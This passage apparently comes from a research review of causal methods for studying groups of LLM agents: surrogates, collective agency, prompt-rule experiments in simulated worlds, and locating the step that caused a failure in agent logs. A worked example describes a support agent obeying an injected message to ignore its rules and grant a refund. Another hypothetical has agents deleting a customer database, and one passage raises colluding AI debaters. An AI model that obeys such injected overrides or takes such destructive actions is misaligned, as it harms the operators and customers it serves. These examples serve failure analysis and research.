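The error is the average distance d between the two models' outcome distributions when the same randomly chosen intervention is applied to both. The distribution η sets how often each intervention is chosen, so a policymaker can give more weight to the likely ones. A low average still allows large errors on some interventions, but it limits how often those interventions are chosen. If the average error is 0.01, interventions with an error of 0.1 or more can make up at most a tenth of the choices.

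Dyer and colleagues built three kinds of surrogate for the grid: standard epidemic equations that ignore location, the same equations followed by a neural network, and a neural network alone. They trained each one twice, once on 1,000 runs without lockdowns and once on 1,000 runs, some of which included five-step lockdowns. The table gives the average squared error on new runs.

| Surrogate | Test runs include lockdowns: trained without them | Test runs include lockdowns: trained with them | No lockdowns in test: trained without them | No lockdowns in test: trained with them |
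|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 22.4 | 8.2 | 4.4 | 18.4 |
| Equations and network | 18.5 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Network alone | 49.4 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

(The scale printed with these figures would put the largest error at 4.9, but the measure as defined cannot exceed 2, so only the comparisons are informative.)

When trained without lockdowns, the network alone had the second-lowest error on ordinary runs but by far the highest on runs with lockdowns. In one example, a lockdown sharply reduced infections in the full simulation, but the equations-and-network surrogate trained without lockdowns predicted that infections would temporarily rise.

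Dyer and colleagues call the two training sets "observational" and "interventional", but they concede in a footnote that both names are wrong, since they set the probabilities and the initial infections themselves in every run. The surrogates that failed were trained on many interventions, but none in which α changed partway through. This suggests only that a surrogate needs training on the kind of intervention it will have to predict.

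Training with lockdowns also made the surrogates less accurate on ordinary runs. Dyer and colleagues describe this loss as minor, which is fair for the two surrogates with networks, but the error of the plain equations more than quadrupled. Those equations have no adjustable parts of their own, so training can only change how the grid's probabilities are converted into the equations' probabilities, and the same conversion has to work for runs with and without lockdowns.

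In a later version of the work, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models*, point out that nobody has to write out the simulator's equations to train a surrogate this way. Running it under a range of interventions and summarising the results is enough. The method could therefore apply to LLM agents, whose equations are huge neural networks, if the runs were affordable. (Surrogates built from the measured responses of single agents are a cheaper route.)

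Checking a surrogate also requires simulation runs. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) took ten systems whose correct simple explanations are known, including an agent-based model of predators and prey, and made broken versions of each explanation. They then tested more than thirty measures of whether an explanation fits. Measures based only on observed behaviour did not reliably distinguish the correct explanations from the broken ones. Their own measure, which is related to the abstraction error, detected most of the broken ones within 30 interventions, but rare faults took more. In one series of tests, an explanation that was wrong in a share p of cases took about 2.5/p interventions to detect. At that rate, a fault that appears once in 1,000 cases takes about 2,500 interventions, or nearly three years of ring-road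 simulations at ten hours each.

The measure also disturbs the variables that the explanation leaves out, to check that they don't matter. In one test, versions of the measure without this step never found the fault, however many interventions they tried. Méloux and colleagues designed both the measure and the tests, so its perfect score is not very surprising. The extra step is still sensible for LLM agents. For example, a summary of the OpenAI test environments that tracked only official messages would have left out the shared cache.

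### Treating a group as one agent

People routinely describe a company or a country as if it were a single agent with a goal. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) uses causal abstraction to define when this is justified. Its models are causal games, which are structural causal models in which some variables are decisions and each decision-maker's policy can respond to changes elsewhere in the model. A group counts as one agent if a simpler model, with a single goal-directed agent in the group's place, correctly predicts how the group responds to interventions. Any behaviour is consistent with an agent that is indifferent to every outcome, so the definition also requires the agent's policy to change in some circumstances.

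The main example from Jørgensen and colleagues is a learning system made up of an actor and a critic. The actor chooses the action that the critic predicts will earn the most reward, and the critic's only objective is to predict accurately. Neither has the objective of maximising reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version, the pair is equivalent to a single agent that does. If the rewards change, the critic's predictions change too, and the actor chooses according to the new predictions.

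They also simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries voting on pollution levels, and tested whether treating each country as an agent could predict the effect of changing the citizens' preferences. When each country adopted its median vote, the prediction error was 88.6% lower than if they had assumed no effect. When a randomly drawn citizen decided for each country, the error was 9.3% higher than if they had assumed no effect. This second result is weaker evidence about agency than it seems, because the outcome changes with every draw, so no single prediction could do well. If the draws were held fixed, each country would behave exactly like one agent, the citizen who decides for it.

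Jørgensen and colleagues ran no experiments on LLM agents, but they suggest using the definition to check that two AI debaters, who are supposed to expose each other's mistakes, are not in effect one agent with a shared goal. Applying it would take some care, because they also prove that, under certain conditions, a group cannot be such an agent if its members' policies never respond to changes elsewhere. LLM agents with frozen weights and fixed prompts seem to have policies of that kind, even though they react to each other's messages.

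### Influence and information flow

*CAMO* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses interventions on LLM populations to discover the causal graph. The system gathers possible causes from background texts and checks them against records of simulated runs. It then tests doubtful links with pairs of runs that differ in one variable and keep all other randomness the same. On a simulated delivery platform whose true graph was known, CAMO scored between 0.74 and 0.96, depending on the language model that ran it, on a scale where 1 means every link is correct and none is missing. Four standard statistical methods, which used only the records, scored between 0.13 and 0.26.

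Interventions account for only part of that gain. Removing the paired runs lowered CAMO's score for identifying everything upstream of the outcome from 0.90 to 0.79, but removing the background texts and the hypotheses drawn from them lowered it to 0.46. Another method, which used a language model's reasoning without statistical tests, scored 0.74 for the graph. The workings of a delivery platform may be easy to guess, but an unfamiliar failure among LLM agents would not be. In two other simulations, where no graph was known, 60% of CAMO's five top-ranked interventions were effective for each of three outcomes, compared with 26% to 50% for the best alternative.

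Another proposal is to measure how information flows between agents. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, recommend causal inference for studying groups of LLM agents, but they also suggest transfer entropy as a way to identify leaders, followers and cascades. In its simplest form, the transfer entropy from agent A to agent B is

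H(Bₜ₊₁ | Bₜ) − H(Bₜ₊₁ | Bₜ, Aₜ),

where H is uncertainty in bits. It measures how much A's current action helps to predict B's next one, beyond what B's current action already reveals.

Suppose two trading agents follow the same feed, which posts "buy" or "sell" at random every minute. A acts on each post after one minute and B after two. Neither can see the other, so forcing A to buy would not affect B. But B's next action always matches A's current one, so the transfer entropy is 1 bit from A to B, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and zero from B to A. By this measure, A would appear to lead B perfectly. Including the feed in the calculation would reduce the 1 bit to zero, but the researcher can only do this if they know about the feed and have a record of it.

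Transfer entropy can also miss real influence. If a planning agent sends a worker the same instruction every round, the transfer entropy is zero because a constant instruction cannot improve any prediction. Deleting the instruction could still change everything the worker does.

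## Experiments that change one local rule

The simplest experiment on a local rule is to add or delete an instruction and run the whole group again. The researcher runs a simulated world with the rule in every agent's prompt and compares the collective outcome with that of a matched baseline. Because runs vary, researchers repeat the comparison and average the differences. The reliability of that average depends on the number of independent observations, which is easy to overcount.

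### Counting runs, not agents

When agents read each other's messages, giving one agent a rule can change how the others behave. Statisticians call this interference. If only half the agents in a run had the rule, the other half might change too after reading their messages, so comparing the two halves would not show what the rule does. Researchers therefore give the rule to every agent in a run or to none, and count each run as one observation, however many agents it contains.

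Suppose a researcher runs five worlds with a rule and five without it. Each world has 100 agents, who always end up unanimous. A false belief takes over three of the worlds with the rule and one of the worlds without it. If the researcher treats each agent as a separate observation, 300 of 500 agents hold the belief with the rule and 100 of 500 without it. That difference of 40 percentage points has a standard error of about 3, which looks like overwhelming evidence that the rule matters. The standard error rises to about 31 points if each world is treated as one observation. If the rule did nothing and four of the ten worlds would have adopted the belief anyway, at least three of those four would have the rule about 26% of the time.

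Agents in a run are usually less alike than this. If each run has m agents, the effective number of observations is

number of agents / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between runs and not between agents in the same run. In the example ρ is 1, so 500 agents are worth 500 / 100 = 5 observations.

In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) studied eight copies of one Qwen model that had to divide a budget. The copies formed two groups of four with different briefings and talked within their groups for 30 rounds. Before and after, they filled in an unrelated ten-item personality questionnaire. Their scores shifted by an average of 1.68 points, summed over five traits, compared with 0.76 for copies that had the same briefings but never talked. Scores shifted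 more in all eight runs with conversation than in any of the five without it. However, much of this shift did not require a partner, because copies that spent the same number of model calls writing privately shifted by 1.45.

The measurements don't quite support the paper's title, because the average can shift without agents in the same run becoming more alike. In this task, the intraclass correlation, which measures that likeness, was slightly negative for the copies that talked and 0.129 for those that never talked. At 0.129, 40 agents provide only about as much information as 21 independent ones. Nothing connected the agents that never talked, so the figure may just be noise from having five runs. The reason to count runs rather than agents is that agents in a run share a history, whatever the noisy estimate of the correlation.

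Whether a study counts agents or runs can change its conclusion. For the effect of the briefings alone, Zheng and colleagues report a p-value of 0.014 when they counted agents and 0.125 when they counted runs. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the briefings had no effect.

Even runs are not always independent. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of how opinions converge in groups of LLM agents, tests each of 36 combinations of model, topic and random seed with the agents alone and on three networks. The seed fixes the agents' starting opinions and some of the networks, so the conditions are well matched. But the study used only three seeds, so many of the 36 combinations share a population, and the paper notes that its confidence intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

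### The RePair method

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) develops a careful version of this design, called RePair. The first of its four steps is to calibrate the simulated world before testing any rule. The researchers fix the features that define the question, such as a racially mixed residential block, and try alternatives for the rest, such as how many actions a household may take in one turn. They use only baseline runs for this, so they cannot pick settings that happen to favour a rule. The calibrated world must run as intended and leave the outcome room to rise or fall.

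Calibration affected whether households in their housing study decided to move. When households could take as many actions as they liked, they spent their turns on conversation and routine, and some decided to move in only one of six runs. When they had to pick one action, some decided to move in all six. The researchers also found in the logs that the program had ignored some decisions to move, so they repaired it and repeated the affected runs. They then applied similar requirements to twelve language models, and only four passed. The results therefore describe models whose households already moved often enough in the baseline, and provide little evidence about the other eight.

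In the second step, the researchers write each candidate mechanism as one sentence and add it to every agent's profile. Before testing a mechanism, they register whether it should raise or lower the outcome. They also write alternative wordings of the sentence that preserve who holds the attitude, what kind of attitude it is and what it is about. A configuration combines one model with one wording each of the rule, the agents' profiles and the description of the world.

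The third step compares each run with its matched baseline, which has the same model, profiles, world and starting conditions but no rule. Let Yᵢ(r) be the collective outcome in configuration i with rule r, and Yᵢ(0) the outcome in the baseline. Let σᵣ be +1 if the rule should raise the outcome and −1 if it should lower it. Then

δᵢ(r) = σᵣ [Yᵢ(r) − Yᵢ(0)]

rule effect = (1/N) Σ δᵢ(r)

control power = rule effect / standard deviation of δᵢ(r).

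A positive effect means that the outcome moved as predicted. Control power measures how consistent the effect is across configurations and is unrelated to statistical power. An effect of 4 points with a standard deviation of 4 has a control power of 1. The paired runs do not share their random draws, so some of the variation in the effect is noise. This noise would limit control power even for a rule that worked equally well in every configuration. Averaging several repeats of each run would reduce the noise and raise control power.

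Finally, the researchers read the record of the agents' actions to check whether the change happened the way the proposed mechanism requires.

### Who leaves a mixed neighbourhood

The housing study simulates a block of 32 homes in mid-century America, where each agent represents a household. At the start, 30% of the households are Black and the rest are white. In each of twenty half-year periods, every household learns about its neighbours and recent departures, then picks one of eleven actions. The program fills vacated homes two at a time, one with a white household and one with a Black household. The outcome is the gap between the rates at which white and Black households leave, in percentage points per period.

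Liu and colleagues tested eight rules in twelve configurations, three for each of the four models. Each configuration had one baseline run and one run for each rule, for a total of 108 runs. They predicted that the first four rules in the table would widen the gap and the other four would narrow it.

| Rule | White households leaving (% per period) | Black households leaving (% per period) | Effect on the gap, in the predicted direction | Control power |
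|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 5.8 | 3.4 | | |
| Minority-status aversion | 11.2 | 5.2 | +3.6 | 1.30 |
| Out-group prejudice | 12.7 | 5.9 | +4.3 | 1.09 |
| Own-group attraction | 8.7 | 3.8 | +2.4 | 0.72 |
| Expectation of flight | 10.4 | 5.9 | +2.1 | 0.57 |
| Integration preference | 3.8 | 3.1 | +1.7 | 0.65 |
| Place attachment | 3.5 | 2.4 | +1.4 | 0.52 |
| Intergroup contact | 5.4 | 3.3 | +0.3 | 0.10 |
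| Collective efficacy | 4.8 | 2.5 | +0.2 | 0.06 |

The published figures are enough to reconstruct approximate 90% intervals, which Liu and colleagues define as the estimate plus or minus 1.65 standard errors. Dividing the effect by the control power gives the standard deviation, and dividing that by √12 gives the standard error. For minority-status aversion, the standard deviation is 3.6 / 1.30 = 2.8 and the standard error is 0.80, so the interval runs from about 2.3 to 4.9 points. For collective efficacy, the standard deviation is 0.2 / 0.06 = 3.3 and the standard error is 0.96, so the interval runs from about −1.4 to 1.8. (This second interval is rough because rounding matters a lot for such small figures.)

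The same arithmetic gives place attachment an interval of 0.1 to 2.7, just above zero, but Liu and colleagues report that it reaches zero. Place attachment is borderline either way, while the other five rules with a control power above 0.5 have intervals clearly above zero.

The gap between white and Black departure rates is a slightly flawed outcome measure. White households left 1.7 times as often as Black households in the baseline, so the gap also widens if every household becomes more likely to move by the same proportion. Under expectation of flight, white departures rose by 79% and Black departures by 74%, so an equal proportional increase for everyone would produce nearly all of the wider gap. Own-group attraction looks more like a mechanism of segregation, since white departures rose by 50% and Black departures by only 12%.

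The behavioural record helps to explain why two of the rules were weak. The intergroup contact sentence told households that they would think better of new neighbours after getting to know them. The sentence should work by increasing contact, but households directed only 34% of their actions at neighbours, compared with 43% in the baseline, so the experiment did not test whether more contact would narrow the gap. Collective efficacy, the belief that neighbours look out for each other, reduced moving by similar amounts in both groups, so the gap hardly changed.

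### How many configurations are enough

Liu and colleagues ran a much larger study of a public-goods game, with 268 configurations across four models, to find out how quickly such results settle. Four participants each receive 20 credits per period and decide how many to put into a shared project. Each credit they put in returns 0.4 credits to every participant, so the group gains but the contributor loses 0.6. Participants can then pay to reduce each other's credits. The study measured how often participants contributed anything, which was 84.8% of decisions in the baseline.

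| Rule | Predicted change | Effect, in the predicted direction (percentage points) | Control power | Change in punishments per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the option that earns most | Less contribution | +78.6 | 2.90 | −4.9 |
| Contribute what you expect of others | More contribution | +12.0 | 0.59 | −3.6 |
| You will not meet these people again | Less contribution | +11.5 | 0.38 | +0.8 |
| You dislike getting less than others | More contribution | +0.4 | 0.01 | +4.6 |
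| You will pay to make a point | More contribution | −2.7 | −0.11 | +15.6 |

Liu and colleagues then drew thousands of smaller samples from the 268 configurations to check how often they led to the same conclusions. The rule with the highest control power was the same in 99.91% of samples of four configurations, and in every sample of eight or more. This consistency is not very impressive, because the leading rule comes close to determining the outcome. That rule is to take the most profitable option, which in this game is to contribute nothing.

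Stable conclusions about the whole set of rules required many more configurations. The test for each rule was whether its 90% interval lay entirely above zero. Samples of 20 configurations agreed with the full study on all five rules only 51.9% of the time. Agreement rose to 80.4% with 40 configurations and 90.3% with 61, but only to 94.2% with 268. Most of the remaining disagreement came from the rule about getting less than others, whose effect is close to zero.

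Control power explains the difference. The estimate divided by its standard error equals control power times √N, so there is about an even chance that a rule's interval will lie above zero when N = (1.65 / control power)². This requires about 8 configurations for a control power of 0.59, 19 for 0.38, and roughly 750 for collective efficacy, whose control power is 0.06. A study with only a dozen configurations can detect strong rules, but it cannot show that a weak rule has no effect.

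The results also depend on how the researchers phrase a rule and where they put it. Each rule had 26 wordings. Every wording of the profit rule sharply reduced contributions, but half the wordings of the rule about getting less than others moved the outcome in the wrong direction. The effects of that second rule's wordings ranged from −1.18 to +0.76 standard deviations of the baseline outcome. Liu and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to wording, which probably explains some of it. But each wording appeared in only 5 to 22 configurations, and if a rule has no effect, about half its wordings will move the outcome in the wrong direction by chance.

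The effects also depended on where the sentence appeared in the profile. When the researchers moved it from the end to near the beginning, the effect of the rule about matching others shrank by 7.9 points from 12.0. The rule about getting less than others went from having no clear effect to reducing contributions by about 10 points. These comparisons used 28 pairs of runs per rule, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain, but a researcher who tried only one position could easily have reached a different conclusion.

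The last rule in the table shows why one outcome may not be enough. In the human experiments on which Liu and colleagues based the game, people kept contributing when they could punish each other. The sentence about paying to make a point more than tripled the number of punishments, yet participants contributed slightly less often. They also gave 1.45 credits more on average, so whether the rule "increased cooperation" depends on which measure the researcher registered. (Later experiments vary the institution of punishment itself.)

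### Contagion before contact

Liu and colleagues also tested explanations of cooperative cascades, in which people who see others contribute go on to contribute more in new groups. Sixteen agents played a version of the public-goods game without punishment at four tables for five periods. They changed tables after each period, and no two agents met twice. Between periods, each agent saw what the others at its last table had contributed.

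One rule told the agents, "You tend to do what the people around you were doing." Across 16 configurations, it raised the average contribution by 1.76 credits from a baseline of 5.93, with a 90% interval entirely above zero. The agents already contributed 7.3 credits in the first period, compared with 5.7 in the baseline, before any of them had seen what the others did. Contagion cannot explain that early increase, although the overall average alone would look like evidence of it. The published averages imply that the effect in the remaining four periods was about 1.8 credits, only slightly more than the 1.6 in the first.

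Influence between agents could explain more of the effect of a rule about social loafing, which told agents that one person easing off makes little difference. The rule lowered contributions by 1.2 credits in the first period and, by the same calculation, by about 1.95 afterwards. The effect may have grown because agents reacted to the low contributions they saw, or because the rule affected them more as the game went on. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have to repeat the experiment without showing the agents any contributions.

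A similar gap appeared in a study of group discussions, where agents followed a rule but the collective outcome did not reliably change. A sentence telling agents to say what they think and not settle for the middle increased the discussion from 2.5 to 6.2 speaking turns per run, but it did not reliably make the group's opinions more extreme.

### Prompts that coordinate a group

An instruction can change how a group works together without changing how often it succeeds. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested this with a guessing game. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents do not see each other's guesses or know the size of the group. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

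Suppose ten agents must make guesses that add up to 235. If all of them guess 23, the total is 230, and if all guess 24, it is 240. Agents that search in the same way will alternate between these two totals forever. They can reach 235 if five guess 23 and five guess 24, so they have to start guessing differently from each other without communicating.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt gave the rules of the game and told agents to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a different character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the characters and told agents to think through what others might guess and adjust their guess "to complement the group". Each group had its own target and counted as one independent observation.

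To measure coordination, Riedl calculated how much the current guesses of three agents reveal about the group's next error:

I₃ = I( Xᵢ,ₜ, Xⱼ,ₜ, Xₖ,ₜ ; Vₜ₊₁ ).

Here X is an agent's guess minus an equal share of the target, V is the group's total error, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Riedl took the median I₃ over all sets of three agents and subtracted its value after shuffling blocks of rounds. I₃ was no higher than in the shuffled data with the plain and persona prompts, but it was clearly higher with the instruction to think about others (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). More groups also contained agents with consistently different guesses under the persona prompt than under the plain one, and the instruction to think about others further increased the number of such groups.

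Riedl also tested for synergy, which is information that two agents' guesses provide only in combination. For example, if the next result depends on whether two guesses differ, neither guess helps predict it alone, but the two together do. The evidence on synergy is much less consistent. In the main test, synergy was significant in 37% of groups with the plain prompt, 44% of groups with personas, and 18% of groups told to think about others. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two, one correction for trends left synergy only in the plain and persona groups, while another left it only in the groups told to think about others.

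None of this made a significant difference to how often the GPT-4.1 groups found the target. Riedl nevertheless concludes that effective performance requires both shared goals and complementary contributions. The conclusion is based on a regression in which synergy and redundancy (information that the agents share) predicted success only in combination. Riedl randomised the prompts but not the synergy, so something else about the successful groups could explain the relationship. A separate estimate of how much the third prompt improved success by increasing synergy was not quite significant (p = 0.053).

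Personas alone may help some models. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 60% of groups with the plain prompt, 75% with personas and 71% with the added instruction. For Qwen3, the figures were 51%, 71% and 58%. The particular characters made no detectable difference for GPT-4.1, so personas may mainly serve to stop identical agents from acting identically. The Qwen3 agents kept getting stuck in endless reasoning, so Riedl added a line to all their prompts telling them to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once. That line complicates the Qwen3 results because it is also a local rule, and it might help in a game where groups benefit when some agents keep the same guess.

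None of the three prompts included the instruction to think about others without also assigning personas, so the experiment cannot show whether the instruction's effect depends on the personas.

### Does the sentence test the mechanism?

All these experiments change the wording of a prompt, which may have effects the researcher didn't intend. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that DeepSeek-R1's answer changed 14.9% of the time. When they only paraphrased one sentence, the answer changed 14.1% of the time. Without the second test, the first would have looked like evidence of gender bias. They describe every prompt edit as a compound treatment, which combines the variable of interest with incidental changes in wording.

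Yang and colleagues propose a better baseline, comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes about as much text or with the addition of an irrelevant sentence. When they applied the paraphrase baseline to an earlier study of medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. Measuring random variation by rerunning the unchanged prompt was not enough, because most of the effects that exceeded this variation did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase. They also showed that their method can detect a real effect. Changing a biography from male to female made a model slightly less inclined to identify the person as a professor instead of a nurse.

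RePair has no such control, because its baseline leaves the rule out, but a general reaction to extra text is a poor explanation of its results. Yang and colleagues counted changes of answer in any direction, whereas RePair averages changes in a direction registered beforehand. Twelve of the 23 rules in the four simulated worlds had a 90% interval entirely in the predicted direction, compared with about one expected if no rule had any effect. A general reaction to extra text should also have moved departures in the same direction each time, but in the housing study the four rules meant to widen the gap raised departures in both groups, and the other four lowered them.

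So the content of the sentences mattered, but that does not show that the agents followed the mechanisms the sentences were named after. Zhao and colleagues argue more generally that a researcher's interpretation of what a model is doing needs its own justification. The sentence for minority-status aversion told families that they would rather not live where "most of the neighbors are not your own kind". At the start this described the Black households, whose neighbours were mostly white, yet white departures rose far more over the run. This may be partly because the block changed, since at the average departure rates white households would become the minority about halfway through. But the models' training data also contains a great deal about white families leaving American cities, and the sentence may simply have prompted the models to reproduce that pattern.

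Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call this problem user drift in *The Illusion of Intervention*. A prompt never specifies a person completely, so the model infers the rest from everything it reads, including the treatment. If a health coach talks in technical terms, the model may start to play a serious athlete. The two conditions then contain different people, so comparing them is no longer like comparing the two arms of a randomised trial. Gui and Toubia (2023) identified the same problem in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, and found that adding more details to the prompt can help, but can also make simulated people give too much weight to whatever it mentions.

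Lin and colleagues test for drift by asking agents about traits the treatment could not change in a real person, such as race or citizenship. If the answers differ between conditions, the treatment has changed who the agent is. They found such differences in several model families. In an opinion survey, adding general details such as income and education at first increased the differences for some models, but adding details closely related to the question reduced them. The same check would be easy to add to the housing study by asking each household about its income or number of children with and without the rule.

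How much this matters depends on what the agents represent. If they represent American families, a sentence that changes the income the model imagines for them spoils the comparison. If the study is about LLM agents themselves, whatever the model infers from the sentence is part of its effect, and a developer who adds the sentence to a deployed agent's prompt will get those inferences too. The experiment can then support the claim that this sentence changes the outcome in these models, but a claim about conformity or fairness in general needs more evidence.

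Testing many wordings makes it unlikely that one odd phrase produced the result, but it cannot remove associations that all the wordings share. Every way of saying that a family dislikes being in the minority, for example, may evoke the same history. Behavioural records can rule out an explanation, as the first-period contributions did for contagion, but a record that fits one explanation may also fit others. To test whether punishment makes agents contribute, for instance, a researcher could have the program impose punishments at random, regardless of what the agents choose, and see whether contributions rise.

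## Finding the step that caused a recorded failure

The experiments in the previous section test whether a rule tends to cause failures. After a failure in deployment, a developer usually has one log and wants to know what caused that particular failure. The two answers can differ. An instruction that makes most groups fail may have had no effect in that run, and a rare mistake may have caused the failure instead.

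In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a benchmark for the narrower question. Given one of 184 logs of failed runs, the task is to name the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 of the logs come from groups that an algorithm designed and 58 from a hand-built system, and human experts decided the correct answers by consensus. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one log as an example. In it, a web-browsing agent retrieves a ranking of films, an assistant then overlooks one film when comparing two rankings, and the group answers five instead of six. The experts labelled the comparison as the decisive mistake. Most logs are harder than this, and *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best original accuracy on the benchmark for identifying the exact step was only about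 14%.

### Actual causes

Checking whether a failure would have happened without a given step can miss the step that caused it, if something else would have produced the same failure. Suppose agent A deletes a customer database, and agent B runs the same command a moment later and finds nothing left to delete. Without A's command, B's would have deleted the database, so this test wrongly concludes that A's command was not a cause.

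Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause solves this by holding some other facts fixed. *AUDITA* (2026), a system for auditing groups of agents, uses a version in which an event is an actual cause of a failure if both happened and if, with some set of other variables held at their actual values, changing the event would have prevented the failure. The cause must also be minimal, so no part of it may pass the test alone. In the example, B's command deleted nothing. With that held fixed, removing A's command leaves the database intact, so A's command is an actual cause. B's is not, and AUDITA discards such commands at the start because their effects never reached the outcome.

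### Replaying from one step

Researchers can run the test as an experiment by replaying the record. They keep the record up to a certain step, replace that step, let the agents run the rest again and compare the outcomes. A plain replay would still give the wrong answer in the database case, because B could delete the database once A's command was replaced.

The researcher has to restore the agents' environment as well as the conversation. If an agent deleted a file before the chosen step, the file has to be missing in the replay too. If the chosen step is the deletion, the file has to be there again. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so Shah's demonstrations use mock tools.

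A copy of a saved state can look perfect and still behave differently from the original run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and continued each one with a fixed script instead of a language model. Copies of the same state always matched each other, but when tools failed 20% of the time, the copies departed from the original run in 20 of the 24 cases. The saved states had left out the current position in the stream of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. The final score was the same throughout, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences change what LLM agents do. They also found no reported measure of how closely replays match the original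 runs for any of the replay methods they examined.

### Three ways to replace a step

Three methods from 2026 differ in what they replace the step with: Shah's Causal Agent Replay, CausalFlow (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026, *CausalFlow*), and AgentLocate (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Who Broke the System?*).

| Method | Replacement | Rest of the run | The step is responsible if |
|---|---|---|---|
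| Causal Agent Replay | A new decision by the same model | Runs again many times | It is the last step whose replacement clearly lowers the failure rate |
| CausalFlow | Up to three corrections written by a model | Runs again, or a model predicts the result | Any correction leads to success |
| AgentLocate | The ideal action | A model reasons about what would happen | It is the earliest step whose correction would lead to success |

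Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and give a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Causal Agent Replay keeps everything before step k, has the model make the decision at step k again from the same history, and runs the rest many times. For a run that failed,

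effect of step k = 1 − P(failure | earlier steps kept, step k redrawn).

Suppose the message fools the agent 30% of the time and only the decision matters. Redrawing the decision lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, an effect of 0.7, while redrawing the confirmation changes nothing. But redrawing the lookup also gives an effect of 0.7, because the agent has to make the decision again. This problem, the run-forward confound, arises because rerunning everything after a step also redraws later chance events, which can make a harmless early step look responsible.

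Shah's remedy is the point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero as the cause of the failure. Here that step is the decision. But the answer can depend on the number of reruns. If rewriting the confirmation would make the agent notice its mistake and cancel the refund 5% of the time, 20 reruns would probably be too few to detect this effect, but a thousand would be enough, and the rule would then select the confirmation instead.

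Redrawing also misses any mistake that the agent makes every time. If the message always fooled the agent, redrawing its decision would never change the outcome, so the method would give that decision an effect of zero. Shah's software can instead force a different action or swap the model, which could reveal such a mistake. Shah tested the method on small artificial models with known causes. In a model with three steps, it correctly picked the second step as the cause. These tests show that the calculation works, but they provide little evidence of how the method would perform on real logs.

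CausalFlow gives a step a Causal Responsibility Score of 1 if any proposed correction turns failure into success, and 0 otherwise. Bonagiri and colleagues tested it on single agents that answered maths, programming, web-search and medical questions, and repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). Only the 201 programming repairs were tested by running the corrected code. For most of the others, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. The researchers checked 30 web-search repairs and 30 medical repairs by hand, and confirmed 91% and 86% of the clear cases, respectively.

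A successful correction is weak evidence that the original step caused the failure, because the model that writes the correction is shown the right answer. The model is told not to use that answer directly, but hiding it still cut the share of successful web-search corrections from 62.6% to 41.4%. Hiding it made almost no difference in maths, perhaps because a capable model can solve a school problem by itself and put the result into almost any step. In another test, with five corrections per step, 100 failed maths runs had 615 steps for which at least two corrections worked. This average of about six steps per run casts doubt on the claim that most failures are caused by one or two steps.

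Bonagiri and colleagues also report that between 68% and 84% of the steps they flagged had a correction that worked. But by their definition, a step is flagged only if a correction worked, so the figure should be 100%. They do not explain the difference.

Xia and colleagues define the decisive step more formally. Let τ be the failed run and R(τ, t) the run that results from replacing the action at step t with the ideal action and letting the same agents continue. Then

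decisive step = min { t : τ fails and R(τ, t) succeeds }.

AgentLocate has a language model judge guess the step from the log, without carrying out this experiment. Three evaluators with different instructions review the guess, and their comments and votes become training data for the judge. With a small Qwen model as judge, AgentLocate found the right agent in 69% of the Who&When test logs from algorithm-designed groups and the exact step in 38%. For the longer logs from hand-built groups, it found the right agent in 62.5% and the exact step in 16.7%. Having the judge read those longer logs one step at a time raised its accuracy on the exact step to 37.5%, but the percentages imply only 24 test logs, so it went from four correct answers to nine.

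The step this definition picks out depends largely on what counts as "ideal". In one log, a recycling expert fails to find bottle prices on Wikipedia, and a validation expert then assumes a price. Xia and colleagues call the assumption the earliest decisive mistake. But if an ideal search would have found the price, the decisive step under their own definition is the search. Deng and colleagues avoid part of this problem by considering only steps that were mistakes, though somebody still has to decide whether an unsuccessful search was a mistake.

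### When either mistake is enough

Two agents separately check whether a supplier is on a sanctions list. Both wrongly report a match, and ordinary code rejects the supplier if either agent reports one. The failure is overdetermined, meaning either mistake alone would have caused it, so correcting only one agent does not prevent it.

CausalFlow would give both reports a score of 0, and no step meets Xia and colleagues' definition. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends that definition to cases where no single correction is enough, by choosing the correction that reduces the failure most. Here, no single correction reduces the failure at all. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, the two reports together are the actual cause, and each is part of it.

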